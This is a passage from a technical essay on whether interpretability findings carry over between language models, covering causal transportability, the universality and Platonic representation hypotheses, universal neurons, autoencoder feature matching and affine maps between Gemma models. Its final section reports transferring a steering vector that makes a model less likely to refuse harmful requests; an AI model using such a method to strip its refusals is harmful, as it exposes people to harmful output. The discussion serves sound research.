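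Omitting a selection node at the weights is easier to defend here than in medicine because training is a computation, and two laboratories that made exactly the same choices, down to the order of the training texts, would get very nearly the same network. But the omission is justified only if the diagram lists every choice that matters. The formula above omits the learning rate, for instance. If the learning rate influences the mechanism and companies choose it differently from academic groups, the weights need a selection node.

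The arrow from weights to mechanism is also unusual, because a mechanism describes what the weights do and isn't a later event that they cause. The arrow causes no problems as long as nobody reasons about changing the mechanism by training while keeping the weights fixed.

*Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) applies part of such a diagram to texts generated by probabilistic automata, simple machines that move between states at random and print a symbol at each step. In its four-variable diagram, the automaton produces a dataset, the dataset produces a trained model, and the model and the automaton together determine performance, or how closely the model's predictions match the automaton's probabilities.

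Snæbjarnarson and colleagues wanted to know how many examples a model needs to learn a certain part of an automaton's behaviour. The usual approach is to generate many datasets, count the relevant examples in each, and compare the counts with the model's performance. They also intervened by generating datasets with an exact number of these examples, without changing the selection of automata.

The researchers used 952 random automaton layouts of 50 states each, 97 of them for the interventions. When they set the number of occurrences of a symbol themselves, the error on that symbol fell as the number grew. In the ordinary datasets, the error rose up to about 250 occurrences and then fell. Datasets with very few occurrences were rare, and the automata that produced them were easier to learn. Someone who had looked only at ordinary datasets could have concluded that more examples make learning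 worse.

A survey of published models carries the same risk. Developers choose architecture, data and post-training together, so a difference between models with different tokenisers may come from something else their developers did differently.

The study covers the path from data to behaviour, with no variable for the architecture, the seed or the mechanism. Its results do suggest that architecture matters for transport. In one task, models had to learn to produce strings with an odd number of b's. As the number of examples grew, the transformer's error levelled off, while the error of an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one symbol at a time, fell to about a tenth of the transformer's. An average over both kinds of network would therefore be a poor guide to a population with a different mix of the two. The team trained each architecture at only one size, so the effect of scale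 remains untested.

For this task they also trained ten networks of each kind per setting and reported only the best one, so that luck in training would not distort the comparison between architectures. That is sensible for their question, but predicting the result for a new seed would also require the other nine networks' results.

### An invented example with tokenisers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose researchers use a fixed procedure to find the attention head that contributes most to arithmetic in each of many models. They ablate that head and measure the drop in accuracy on a set of sums. Accuracy falls by an average of 0.40 in models that split numbers into single digits, and by 0.10 in models that represent several digits as one token, as Llama 3 8B does with 347.

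Of the models they studied, 80% split numbers into digits. The mean drop is

$$0.8 \times 0.40 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.34.$$

In the population they want to know about, only 30% of the models do. The first transport formula, with tokenisation in place of age, gives

$$0.3 \times 0.40 + 0.7 \times 0.10 = 0.19.$$

Using the studied mean without adjustment would overstate the effect by almost 80%. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, objects to pooling studies this way, calling it "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". He proposes breaking the desired effect into parts and taking each part from a study that can supply it. The figure for digit-splitting models could then come from one laboratory's models, and the figure for the other models from a second laboratory's.

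The calculation is valid if models with the same kind of tokenisation show the same average drop in both populations. In terms of selection diagrams, among models that split numbers the same way, no other difference between the populations may influence the size of the drop. The procedure for finding the head must also be the same everywhere, since otherwise "ablating the head" would refer to different interventions.

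One way for this to fail is that the digit-splitting models in the study had something else in common. Suppose that three quarters of them had trained on many worked sums and lost 0.50 when the researchers ablated the head, while the other quarter had not and lost only 0.10. The average is the 0.40 above. If only a quarter of the digit-splitting models in the target population had such training, their average drop would be

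$$0.25 \times 0.50 + 0.75 \times 0.10 = 0.20,$$

and the mean for the whole target population would be 0.13, not 0.19. Tokenisation would then be a stand-in for training data, as language skill was for age. The remedy is to weight by both properties, provided the researchers can find out what data the target models trained on. Developers often don't publish this.

Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the researchers studied ten models, eight that split numbers into digits and two that don't, and that the drop has a standard deviation of 0.10 within each group. The standard error of the mean is then about 0.03 before reweighting and about 0.05 after, because reweighting puts 70% of the weight on the average of only two models.

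The meaning of "30% of the models" also depends on how the population is defined. Trott points out that researchers find it hard to specify the population their claims are about. One could count every published model equally, or weight each model by how many people use it, in which case a few chatbots would make up most of the population. The formula works with either definition, but the answers may be very different.

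Even a correct population mean doesn't give the effect in a particular model. If every digit-splitting model lost 0.40 and every other model lost 0.10, no model in the target population would lose the mean of 0.19. Someone interested in a single model should find out how it splits numbers and use the figure for that group. But 0.40 is also an average, and it would be the same if half of the digit-splitting models lost 0.70 and the other half lost 0.10.

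### Use in interpretability so far

In an appendix, Joshi and colleagues ask whether a hypothetical steering vector that makes GPT-4 more honest on certain prompts would also work on other prompts, on other models and under conditions that nobody tested during development. They write that causal inference has tools for such questions, but that interpretability research has largely not adopted them.

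The concrete proposals that Joshi and colleagues make in their main text concern model editing, in which researchers change a model's parameters to alter, for example, a fact it states. Such edits sometimes stop working when someone rephrases the question. Joshi and colleagues see these failures as the predictable result of unexamined transportability assumptions. They suggest testing whether the theory can predict, before an edit is made, which prompts the edit will carry over to. This is a good place to start because the functions stay fixed within one edited model and only the prompts change. However, success there would not show that the theory works between models.

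*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) is about research on foundation models in general, but it deals directly with differences between models. It defines the effect of a treatment separately for each training recipe. Researchers often can't afford to study the recipe they care about, so they study a proxy, such as a smaller version or a model from another family. The paper calls the proxy externally valid if the effect is the same for both recipes.

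Pearl and Bareinboim would call this direct transportability, the case in which a result needs no adjustment, as in the second version of the New York example. This requirement is stricter than necessary. The tokeniser example fails it because the effect is 0.34 in one population and 0.19 in the other, yet the researchers can compute the second figure from what they know. They also can't check equality in advance, because that would take the experiment on the target that the proxy was supposed to replace. To expect equality, they need a reason why the recipes' differences don't matter for this effect, and a selection diagram is a way to write that reason down.

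## The universality hypothesis and the evidence for it

Researchers who apply a finding to a model with a different training recipe need a reason to think that the difference doesn't matter. The universality hypothesis, that separately trained networks form the same features and circuits, would give them one for many models at once. If it is true, the mechanism stays the same across at least some range of architectures, training data and seeds, and researchers can apply the finding within that range without adjusting it.

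In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues asked whether different neural networks learn the same representations. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports that Li and colleagues found that networks learn the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same individual directions within them. Olah and colleagues went further in their 2020 essay, where they hoped for a periodic table of features and speculated that similar features and circuits form in a wide range of models.

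### Four versions of the claim

"Universality" can refer to at least four things that two models might have in common:

| Version | What the models share | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Same information | One can read the same facts off their activations | Fit a probe to each model |
| Same geometry | They place the same inputs close together or far apart | Compare the distances between inputs |
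| Same features | Single neurons or directions respond to the same inputs | Match neurons or directions by correlation |
| Same causal role | Changing the matched parts changes the outputs alike | Intervene in both models |

Models can share geometry without sharing features. Rotating a map by 30 degrees doesn't change the distances between towns, but left to right no longer means west to east. Similarly, two networks may arrange words in the same pattern even though no neuron in one behaves like any neuron in the other.

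Of the four versions of universality, only a shared causal role supports predictions about what an intervention will do in another model, and most of the evidence concerns the other three. Gurnee and colleagues add that universality is always relative to some change between models, such as a different seed, size or dataset, and that it is usually a matter of degree.

### Why networks might converge

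The best-known argument for convergence comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They hold that networks trained on different kinds of data, even text and pictures, are approaching the same statistical model of reality. The name alludes to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. The argument has four premises:

1. **Same data.** Texts and pictures are records of one world, so models trained on enough of them learn about the same thing.
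2. **Same objective.** Predicting varied data amounts to solving many tasks at once.
3. **Few good solutions.** The more tasks a representation has to serve, the fewer representations can serve them all.
4. **Larger models get closer.** A larger network can express more functions, so it is more likely to find the best one. Networks also favour simple solutions, which keeps large ones from finding needlessly complicated ones.

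Huh and colleagues qualify the premise about data. They point out that the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" has no obvious picture, and that no description conveys everything about a total solar eclipse. Models can converge only on what their data have in common, which also limits convergence between a language model trained mostly on English prose and one trained mostly on program code. The premise about objectives fits base models better than finished chatbots, because developers pursue different aims in post-training.

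Even if few solutions remain, two models could still learn different ones. Networks trained only on modular addition can learn different ways to do it. A language model has to solve vastly more tasks, which should rule out many alternatives, but nobody knows how many are left. The appeal to simplicity also works only if what is simple for one architecture is simple for another. In the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained, weakening the attention favoured the Pizza algorithm over the Clock algorithm, so the solution the networks learned depended on their architecture.

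Huh and colleagues also mention that models may resemble one another partly for reasons unrelated to the reality they represent. Researchers share design preferences, often aim for humanlike performance, and favour methods that suit the available hardware. Similarity that arises this way need not extend to a model built in a new way.

For an idealised world, they derive what the shared representation would be. The networks in this world learn to tell observations that occur close together from ones that do not. With enough data and capacity, such a network gives two observations $a$ and $b$ vectors $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ whose inner product is

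$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)} + c,$$

where $P(a \mid b)$ is the probability of finding $a$ near $b$ and $c$ is a constant. If thunder occurs near lightning eight times as often as it does in general, the inner product of their vectors is $\log 8 + c$. When every event corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, these probabilities are the same for pictures and sentences, so a picture model and a text model arrive at the same inner products.

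A language model predicts the next token instead, so the proof doesn't cover it directly. The conclusion is also limited to geometry. Rotating all the vectors leaves every inner product unchanged, so even in this idealized setting two models may share no neurons.

### Counting shared neighbours

Vectors from different models differ in length and in the meaning of their coordinates, so researchers can't compare them directly. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. Take $n$ items, such as pictures with captions, where one model sees the pictures and the other the captions. For each item $i$, each model lists the $k$ other items whose vectors are most similar to that item's vector. Call these lists $N_k^a(i)$ and $N_k^b(i)$. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average overlap between the two lists:

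$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^a(i)\cap N_k^b(i)|}{k}.$$

If $k=10$ and the two lists for a lighthouse have three items in common, the lighthouse scores 0.3. A random list of neighbours would score $k/(n-1)$ on average.

Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another. Language models were also more similar to image models the better they predicted text. This second comparison used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and measured what share of a picture's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models, which would be about 0.01 by chance. The score only reached 0.16, an average of fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

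*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the score depends only on which items are neighbours, while the idealised theory implies that the distances agree too. A high score would therefore leave that part of the theory untested.

### Null baselines and sample size

Other measures do take distances into account. A common one is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all pairwise similarities between items at once. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that such scores increase with model size even when two models have nothing in common.

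One reason is width. Suppose two models give $n$ items random, unrelated vectors with $d_x$ and $d_y$ coordinates. CKA depends on the covariance between each coordinate of one model and each coordinate of the other. The true covariances are all zero, but in a finite sample each estimate is slightly off, and the squared errors add up to an expected

$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}.$$

CKA then divides by each model's similarity to itself, which leaves a spurious score that grows roughly with $d/n$, the number of coordinates per item. This ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8 in the comparison of text and pictures.

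Depth has a similar effect. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair of layers and report the best score. Comparing two 12-layer models gives 144 chances of a high score, while comparing a 12-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 384.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling which caption belongs to which picture and computing the score again, many times over. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

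$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right),$$

where $s$ is the original score and $\tau$ the level that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If $s=0.50$ and $\tau=0.40$, the calibrated score is only 0.17. When the reported score is the best over all pairs of layers, they take the best over all pairs in each shuffle too.

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of language and image models with 204 pairs. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that the evidence for convergence in overall geometry largely disappears. That is a little strong given the remaining correlation of 0.45, but calibration clearly affected the two measures differently. They instead propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that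 models converge on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the agreement is as local as this suggests. In a set of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, and some are not very similar to it because the set contains nothing closer. When the neighbours were drawn from 15 million items, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but identical representations would agree at every level of detail. Agreement on the nearest 1% stayed stable as the set grew, so the models seem to agree on broad categories. Within a category, they differ on which items are most similar. For a photo of a car, the nearest neighbours in an image model may be other cars in the same pose, while those in a language model are captions about the same make.

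Koepke and colleagues also found that the link between a language model's strength and its similarity to image models weakened for recent models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that models converge in structure rather than geometry. It also uses a measure that links all the items in the shortest possible network, and the overlap between two models' networks increased with model size. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus on what the representations converge to.

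Most of this dispute is about text and pictures. When Koepke and colleagues compared models trained on the same kind of data, agreement stayed stable as the set grew. The objections therefore count more against the claim that models approach reality than against the claim that language models resemble one another, which is the claim that matters for transport. But the resemblance may come from similar training texts and designs rather than from a common reality. If so, there is less reason to expect it in a target model with different training texts or a different design.

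### Neurons that recur across seeds

Gurnee and colleagues looked for shared features in individual MLP neurons, the simplest place to look. They compared five GPT-2 medium networks trained from different random seeds, and repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. A new seed was the smallest change they could make, so the result would give a rough upper limit on how much models with larger differences share.

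They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one network, they found the neuron in each of the other four with the most similar activations, as measured by correlation. Some resemblance is unavoidable when there are nearly 100,000 candidates, so they needed a baseline. They mixed the neurons in each layer of the other network by a random matrix, which keeps nearly all the layer's information but spreads it over new "neurons", and searched these for the best match too. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is

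$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Big(\max_{j}\rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_{j}\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\Big),$$

where $M$ is the set of other networks, $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ the correlation with neuron $j$ of network $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}$ the correlation with mixed neuron $j$. A neuron whose best matches average 0.8, against 0.2 for the mixtures, has an excess of 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5.

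Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium passed, or about 1.3%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. The neurons that passed were usually easy to interpret. Many respond to a single word, and 18 of the 26 letters have a neuron that responds to the letter and to tokens that begin with it. Others respond to the previous token, to the position in the text, or to topics such as medicine.

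The small proportion shows that most neurons are not shared, but it is much weaker evidence about whether features are. A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, so two networks could represent the same features but distribute them differently over their neurons, and this test would not detect the similarity.

Gurnee and colleagues also examined neurons' output weights to see which tokens each neuron makes more or less likely. In all five GPT-2 medium networks, neurons that promote a coherent group of tokens, such as years, become more common after about the middle layer, and neurons that suppress such a group become predominant in the last layers. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. This general pattern held across seeds, sizes and two model families, although few individual neurons had counterparts even in another seed.

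Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 small networks through training. They used the same kind of baseline but only 5 million tokens, and compared a reference network with one other network at a time instead of averaging over four. The share of universal neurons rose slowly and depended heavily on the threshold:

| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
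|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 makes the share of neurons that count as universal nearly five times larger, and Gurnee and colleagues concede that no principle determines where to set it. The estimate that about 5% of neurons are universal therefore depends partly on the threshold. The universal neurons were at least stable, since more than 80% of those identified at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

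Nandan and colleagues also ablated the neurons by setting their outputs to zero. Zeroing all the universal neurons changed the network's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others reportedly changed them very little. This is hard to believe, because the others make up about 94% of the MLP neurons. The result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

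If neurons are the wrong unit, researchers can look for directions instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a combination of a few directions from a long list. It computes

$$h = \sigma(Wx+b), \qquad \hat{x} = W'h,$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $W'$ so that $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$ while most entries of $h$ stay at or near zero. Each entry of $h$ is a candidate feature, and the corresponding column of $W'$ is its direction. The hope is that each entry responds to one property, such as "this text is about the colour blue".

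Michael Lan and colleagues compared such features across models in 2024. *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lan's team paired Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, and a first-generation Gemma model with a second-generation one of similar size. They matched features by correlation and found more similarity than chance would produce in almost all layers after the input, with the most in the middle layers.

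Son and colleagues applied the method to two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most, using each feature only once. They then compared the autoencoders' weights for the paired features using SVCCA, which finds the combinations in one set that best match combinations in the other and averages their correlations. The highest score was 0.73, between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger. Early layers scored about 0.35, and random pairings averaged between 0.005 and 0.034.

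The matching procedure pairs as many features as it can, however poor the match, so the share it pairs isn't meaningful. A score of 0.73 doesn't mean that 73% of the features matched. The score also depends on the measure. RSA, which compares the distances between features, never rose above 0.22 for the same pairs. Random pairing is also a weak baseline because it skips the matching step, so it doesn't show what the procedure would find in, say, an untrained network.

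Groups of features on related subjects gave mixed results. Features for nature and people together scored 0.63, compared with 0.17 for random pairings, while those for countries and people scored 0.03, compared with 0.13. Son and colleagues suggest that models are unlikely to group countries with people. But the two results also come from different pairs of layers, so the choice of subjects may not explain the difference.

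The study concludes that practitioners can build interpretability tools on the smaller model and use them "unchanged" on the larger, but the evidence doesn't support this. The study did not test any tool on either model. The two models' activation vectors also have different lengths, so a tool that reads or changes activations would need at least a conversion between them.

### Different autoencoders for the same model

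An autoencoder's features depend on its own training as well as on the language model. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same model learn different features when only their random seeds differ. This complicates comparisons between models. If a feature has no counterpart in a second model's autoencoder, the second model may lack that feature, or its autoencoder may have failed to learn it.

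An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose two models share half their features, and each autoencoder finds any given feature of its model with a probability of 60%, independently of the other. Of the features found in the first model, only

$$0.5 \times 0.6 = 30\%$$

will have a counterpart in the second model's list. A researcher who saw only this number would think that most features differ. Training a second autoencoder on the first model would reveal the problem, because its list would contain only 60% of the first list's features even though the model is the same. Dividing 30% by 60% recovers the true share of one half.

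The correction works only if every feature is equally easy to find. If autoencoders reliably find common features and often miss rare ones, the matches will mostly be common features, and the models will look more alike than they are. Positive results also need care, because a match shows that two autoencoders found similar features, but a different pair might have found a different set. If several sets describe the same activations about equally well, it is unclear in what sense any of them contains "the" features of the model.

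A comparison between models should therefore also compare autoencoders trained on one model with different seeds. Without this baseline, a reader cannot tell whether a similarity of 0.73 between two Gemma models is low or close to the highest value the method can give.

### What, where and how in two code models

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) studied two independently trained coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. It started from concepts in the grammar of two programming languages, such as the "for" loop, with 58 from Python and 57 from Rust. It did not use autoencoders because the features of two models have no built-in correspondence.

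For each concept, he wrote prompts that used it in varied settings and recorded the set $A$ of neurons that were active in all of them. He also recorded the set $B$ of neurons active in a second set of prompts, where the keyword appeared without its grammatical role, such as the word "for" in a comment. The concept fraction $|A \setminus B|/|A|$ is the share of neurons in $A$ that respond to the concept and not just to the word. It can be computed for any model with MLPs, without matching neurons across models.

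Wilam found that largely the same concepts receive their own neurons in Qwen and DeepSeek. The two models' rankings of concepts by concept fraction had a correlation of 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. However, the processing happens at different depths, with the concept fraction peaking at layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and at layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. The sets of active neurons also grow differently from layer to layer, since for some keywords Qwen had an early spike that DeepSeek lacked. Wilam concludes that universality is a property of content and not of how the computation is organised.

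The difference in location is convincing because it appears in both languages and is far too large to be due to the number of layers. The agreement on content is harder to interpret. With a correlation of 0.65, one model's ranking explains less than half of the variation in the other's. Both models also received the same prompts, and Wilam notes that the concept fraction depends heavily on how ambiguous a keyword is, so some of the agreement may come from the programming languages and the prompts. Running the same prompts through untrained networks would show how much.

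One result even suggests a difference in content. In Qwen, nine Rust keywords for types and traits shared an unusually large number of neurons, despite having little syntax in common. Wilam did not detect this group in DeepSeek. But the comparison was at layer 14, well past the layers where DeepSeek's concept fraction peaks, so it may have missed a similar group in an earlier layer.

### From similar activations to equal effects

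Two neurons with correlated activations respond to the same texts, but their effects on the output depend on other weights and may even be opposite. Gurnee and colleagues found both neurons that promote years and neurons that suppress them. The suppressing neurons are far more active when the next token is a year, presumably because that is when a year seems plausible. A search by correlation might therefore match a neuron that makes years more likely in one network with a neuron that makes them less likely in another. Someone who expected ablation to have the same effect in both networks would get the sign wrong.

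Even two neurons with the same role can differ in how much their networks depend on them. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates of universal neurons, and if only one of two networks has a near-duplicate, ablating the neuron will matter only in the other. Conversely, Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which networks agreed functionally even though their internal representations were misaligned.

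The studies of the Platonic hypothesis described above and Son and colleagues compared representations without intervening on the models. Nandan and colleagues ablated universal neurons as a group within each network. Wilam ablated neurons only in Qwen and only for Python. Of the seven concepts he lists, four passed his test clearly, two passed narrowly, and one failed. None of these experiments checked whether a part of one model has the same effect as its counterpart in another.

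In GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that makes the network less certain of its next token while leaving the order of the candidates mostly unchanged. They tested this by fixing the neuron's activation at various values and observing how the predictions changed. They repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small and found a similar neuron with an even clearer effect. They had identified the GPT-2 medium neuron by its weights, which were large but barely favoured any token over another, rather than by correlated activations. Weights may be the better guide for finding such neurons because they determine what a neuron does to the output.

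In model stitching, an older method, researchers run the first layers of one network, convert the activations with a simple trained layer, and feed them into the later layers of another. Huh and colleagues describe work from 2015 in which image networks combined this way still performed well, especially when the join was in an early layer. Good performance shows that the second network can use the converted activations from the first, but not that ablating a particular part would do the same damage in both. The trained layer may also contribute to the performance.

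The missing experiment would be easy to run on the GPT-2 seeds. Researchers could ablate each neuron of a matched pair in its own network and compare how the predictions change on the same texts. The baseline would be unmatched neurons from the same layers that are active about as often. If the effects were no more similar for matched pairs than for unmatched ones, correlated activations would not justify transporting the result of an intervention, even between networks that differ only in their seed.

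## How much must be known about the target model

If researchers ablate matched neurons in two networks to compare the effects, they learn directly what the ablation does in the second network and no longer need the first to predict it. Critics of animal research have raised the same difficulty about using rats to predict effects in humans.

### The extrapolator's circle

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains the difficulty with a short causal chain. Experiments on population A have shown that X changes Z, which changes Y. To find out whether X also affects Y in population B, a researcher might check whether X changes Z in B and whether Z changes Y in B. If both are true, X affects Y in B, but the researcher has learned this entirely from B and has used the experiments on A only to decide which mechanism to look for.

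Khosrowi credits the objection to a 1996 work by LaFollette and Shanks and to the philosopher Daniel Steel, whose 2008 book *Across the Boundaries* calls it the extrapolator's circle. One can avoid the circle by assuming that a result carries over unless there is a known reason why it shouldn't, which Steel calls simple induction. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott objects that extrapolation would then be easiest to justify where people know least, because they would know of the fewest differences. For example, someone who had read nothing about a new chatbot would be justified in applying results from GPT-2 to it.

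Researchers could also treat the animal result as a hypothesis and test it on humans, but they mostly use animals because they can't run that test. Steel therefore asks for partial evidence about the target that justifies relying on the experiment but doesn't settle the question by itself. For a language model, such evidence might be its parameters, its outputs, or its activations on ordinary text.

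### Comparing only the stages that matter

Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison that moulds produce. It causes cancer in rats, but researchers didn't find that it does in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also carried hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. A trial on people would have been unethical, so researchers needed another way to find out whether humans respond like rats or like mice.

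Steel calls their approach comparative process tracing. A researcher first works out the mechanism in the animal, then compares the species only at the stages where they are likely to differ in a way that matters. Late stages are the most useful to compare if every effect of the poison has to pass through them, because any earlier difference would then show up there too.

As Trott recounts, the first phase of breaking down the poison was similar in all three species, and even faster in mice. In the second phase, mice detoxified it very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rat livers, the breakdown product bound to DNA, and the affected cells had unusually many mutations of one kind. Researchers saw the same kind of mutation in human cells in the lab. Steel concludes that the rat is the better model for humans, although nobody had traced the whole process in a human.

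The evidence is less informative about the size of the effect. Rats had considerably less of the poison bound to their DNA than human cells did, so Trott suggests that the effect in rats might be a lower bound for the effect in humans. He adds that the difference could come from comparing living rats with human cells in a dish.

The method also depends on every causal route passing through the late stage. If aflatoxin also caused cancer in rats by a route that left no such mutations, and humans lacked that route, the comparison wouldn't reveal the difference. Ruling this out requires further knowledge of humans, so some of the circularity remains.

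### Khosrowi's objections

Khosrowi thinks that many methods of extrapolation still require too much knowledge of the target. He has in mind econometric methods that adjust an effect for measured differences between populations, as the first transport formula did for age. He distinguishes three ways populations can differ: a variable may take different values, it may matter to a different degree, or the mechanism may have a different structure. Reweighting deals only with differences in a variable's values.

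In his example, smaller classes improve pupils' results more when the teachers are good. If $X$ is the reduction in class size and $W$ the quality of the teachers, the improvement per unit of $X$ is

$$\frac{\Delta Y}{\Delta X} = b + gW,$$

where $g$ is the degree to which teacher quality matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experiment in one district gives $b=1$ and $g=2$, and that $W=1$ in a second district. The prediction for the second district is 3. But if $g$ is only 0.5 there, the true effect is 1.5, and knowing $W$ exactly doesn't help. To measure $g$ in the second district by experiment, researchers would have to change class sizes there, which would give them the answer directly.

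This objection applies when someone has to justify leaving a selection node out of the diagram, before using Pearl and Bareinboim's theorems. The theorems still hold, because they are conditional on certain mechanisms being the same in both populations. In a language model, the equivalent of $g$ might be how strongly the later layers respond to a change in layer 12.

Khosrowi's objection to Steel depends on whether the cause has already occurred in the target. In the aflatoxin case, people had eaten the poison and some had developed cancer, so researchers were attributing an effect they had already seen. A government considering a new policy has to predict an effect, and the policy has left no traces to compare. Khosrowi argues that in such cases, quantitative observational data can't show whether two populations are similar enough, and he recommends considering qualitative evidence as well.

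Interventions on language models are nearly always of this predictive kind. But researchers have an advantage over economists because they can give two models the same text and record everything that happens inside. The activations of one layer at all positions in the text are also a perfect bottleneck, because the later layers receive nothing else. If comparing ordinary activations at such a layer were enough to predict an intervention's effect there, the comparison would be the partial evidence that Steel asks for. Several studies have tried this by learning a map from one model's activations to another's.

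### Shared features and an affine map

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that models with the same tokeniser and the same training data represent text by the same set of features, although each model has room for only part of them. In symbols, let $c(x)$ be a long list of numbers saying how strongly each feature is present in the text $x$. Let $W_U$ be a matrix with one row per feature, giving that feature's direction in a large shared space. The text then has the position $u(x) = W_U^\top c(x)$ in that space. The studied model $S$ and the target model $T$ each see their own projection of it:

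$$h^S(x) = P_S^\top u(x) + b^S, \qquad h^T(x) = P_T^\top u(x) + b^T.$$

Here $h^S$ and $h^T$ are the two models' activations at a chosen layer, $P_S$ and $P_T$ the projections, and $b^S$ and $b^T$ constant offsets. To get from one model to the other, one undoes the projection of $S$ and applies that of $T$:

$$h^T(x) \approx A\,h^S(x) + p, \qquad A = P_T^\top (P_S^\top)^{+}, \qquad p = b^T - A\,b^S.$$

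A map of this form, which multiplies by a matrix and then adds a constant, is called affine. The symbol $+$ marks the pseudo-inverse, which comes as close as possible to undoing a projection.

A projection usually can't be undone completely. Suppose the shared space has three dimensions, for French, dogs and capital letters, and the smaller model keeps only the first two. No map can recover capitalization from the smaller model's activations, except as far as it correlates with the other two features. The derivation therefore works only if the smaller model has kept everything the larger one uses, and a larger model presumably has room for features that the smaller one lacks. Bello and colleagues used Gemma-2 models whose activations have 2,304 numbers in the smaller model and 3,584 in the larger, so the matrix's outputs can span at most 2,304 of the larger model's dimensions.

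Bello and colleagues offer some direct evidence for shared features. They tested how well a linear map could turn the feature directions that sparse autoencoders had found in one model into those found in the other, using 16,384 directions from each. The error's norm was about 114, much lower than for random matrices of the same dimensions, and they call this strong evidence.

Simple arithmetic suggests that the map did no better than chance. If each direction has length 1, as is common for such autoencoders, the list for the smaller model has a norm of $\sqrt{16384} = 128$. An error of 114 then leaves $(114/128)^2$, or 79%, of the squared length unexplained. The map therefore explained 21%, while a map with 3,584 inputs would explain about 22% of 16,384 unrelated rows by chance ($3584/16384$). Random matrices can have much larger errors simply because their entries are larger. The error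 calculation also paired features by their number in each list, but nothing makes two separately trained autoencoders number their features in the same order. So the case for the hypothesis rests on the steering experiments.

### From a small Gemma to a larger one

To fit the map, Bello and colleagues ran both models on the same ten million tokens of text and recorded each model's activations at layer 20. They then chose $A$ and $p$ to minimize the average distance between $A\,h^S(x) + p$ and $h^T(x)$. The text for the base models came from The Pile, a large public collection. For the post-trained models, a third of the text was chat conversations.

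Next they found a steering vector in the 2-billion-parameter model by subtracting its average activation on one set of prompts from its average on a contrasting set. They applied the map to this vector, scaled the result to a chosen strength, and added it to the activations of the 9-billion-parameter model. Their formula for the mapped vector is $Av + p$, but it should not include the constant $p$, which cancels when you subtract one mapped activation from another. If $p$ is large, every transferred vector contains the same large extra component, whatever behaviour it is meant to produce.

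In one demonstration, they steered the larger model towards talking about dogs. A continuation about people's fear of change became one about a dog-catcher, fleas and a puppy's first obedience trial. They also transferred vectors for French and for capital letters. These vectors worked better when the map started from the smaller model's autoencoder features rather than from its activations, presumably because less information was lost.

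A second test used a vector that makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. At each steering strength, GPT-4.1 rated 15 responses as harmless or not. The transferred vector changed the ratings about as much as one taken from the larger target model itself. The sample is small, but the comparison includes the important baselines, the unsteered model and the target's own vector.

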